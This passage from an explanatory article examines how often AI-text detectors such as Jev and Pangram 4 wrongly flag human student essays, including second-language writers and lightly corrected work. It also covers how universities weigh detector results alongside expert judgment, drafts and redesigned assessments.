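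The 5% rate could also be higher on new texts. The table compares this example with other results from the same test and from Pangram 4, again with 100 humanized essays and 900 human ones. Pangram 4's figures are based on its average detection rate of 89% on humanized benchmarks and its average false-positive rate of about 0.3%. In the last row, 200 of the 900 human writers had a model make minor corrections, and Pangram 4 flags 54.6% of those essays, the same rate as in GEDE.

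| Detector | Humanized essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Share of flags on humanized essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, 5% false positives | 57 | 45 | 56% |
| Jev, threshold of 0.5 | 80 | 216 | 27% |
| Pangram 4 | 89 | 3 | 97% |
| Pangram 4, with 200 corrected essays | 89 | 111 | 44% |

With a detector as accurate as Pangram 4, the university's rules on editing affect how many flags are wrong more than the detector's errors on purely human text do. If the university forbids all AI help, nearly all of the 200 flags in the last row are correct. If it allows minor corrections, more than half are for students who followed the rules. These rates come from different collections of texts, so a real class could produce quite different numbers.

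False positives may also be more common for some groups of writers than for others. Suppose 100 of the 900 human essays in the first row are by students writing in a second language, and 25 of the 45 false flags are on their essays. The detector then wrongly flags 25% of these students and 2.5% of the others, although its overall rate is still 5%. Repeated checks add to the problem, because a student whose style resembles a model's may be flagged on one assignment after another, and a second flag is then only weak confirmation of the first.

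Washington State University doesn't allow a detector's result as the sole support for an accusation. Its hearing boards look for patterns, inconsistencies and corroboration from several sources, according to its *Academic Integrity Best Practices for Instructors*. An instructor's own judgment could be one of these sources, but Davis warns that even experts wrongly flag 4% or more of human texts. That figure comes from the study by Russell and colleagues, in which the majority vote of five experts flagged none of the 150 human articles. A university could likewise have several experienced readers judge a disputed essay independently, though they would need more time than a single instructor.

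Drafts and editing histories can help an honest student show how an essay developed, although autotypers make editing histories easier to fake. Goldbach wants universities to assess how students develop and defend their work instead of grading only the final essay. Davis urges instructors to redesign assessments so that some parts are secure against AI.

That would require changing a large part of current coursework. Goldbach summarizes research that England's higher education regulator and the charity Advance HE published in November 2026, based on the views of 244 staff and 91 students. The research found that "a significant proportion" of assessments are unsupervised, and that students can use AI to complete many of them to a high standard with little work of their own, sometimes within minutes.
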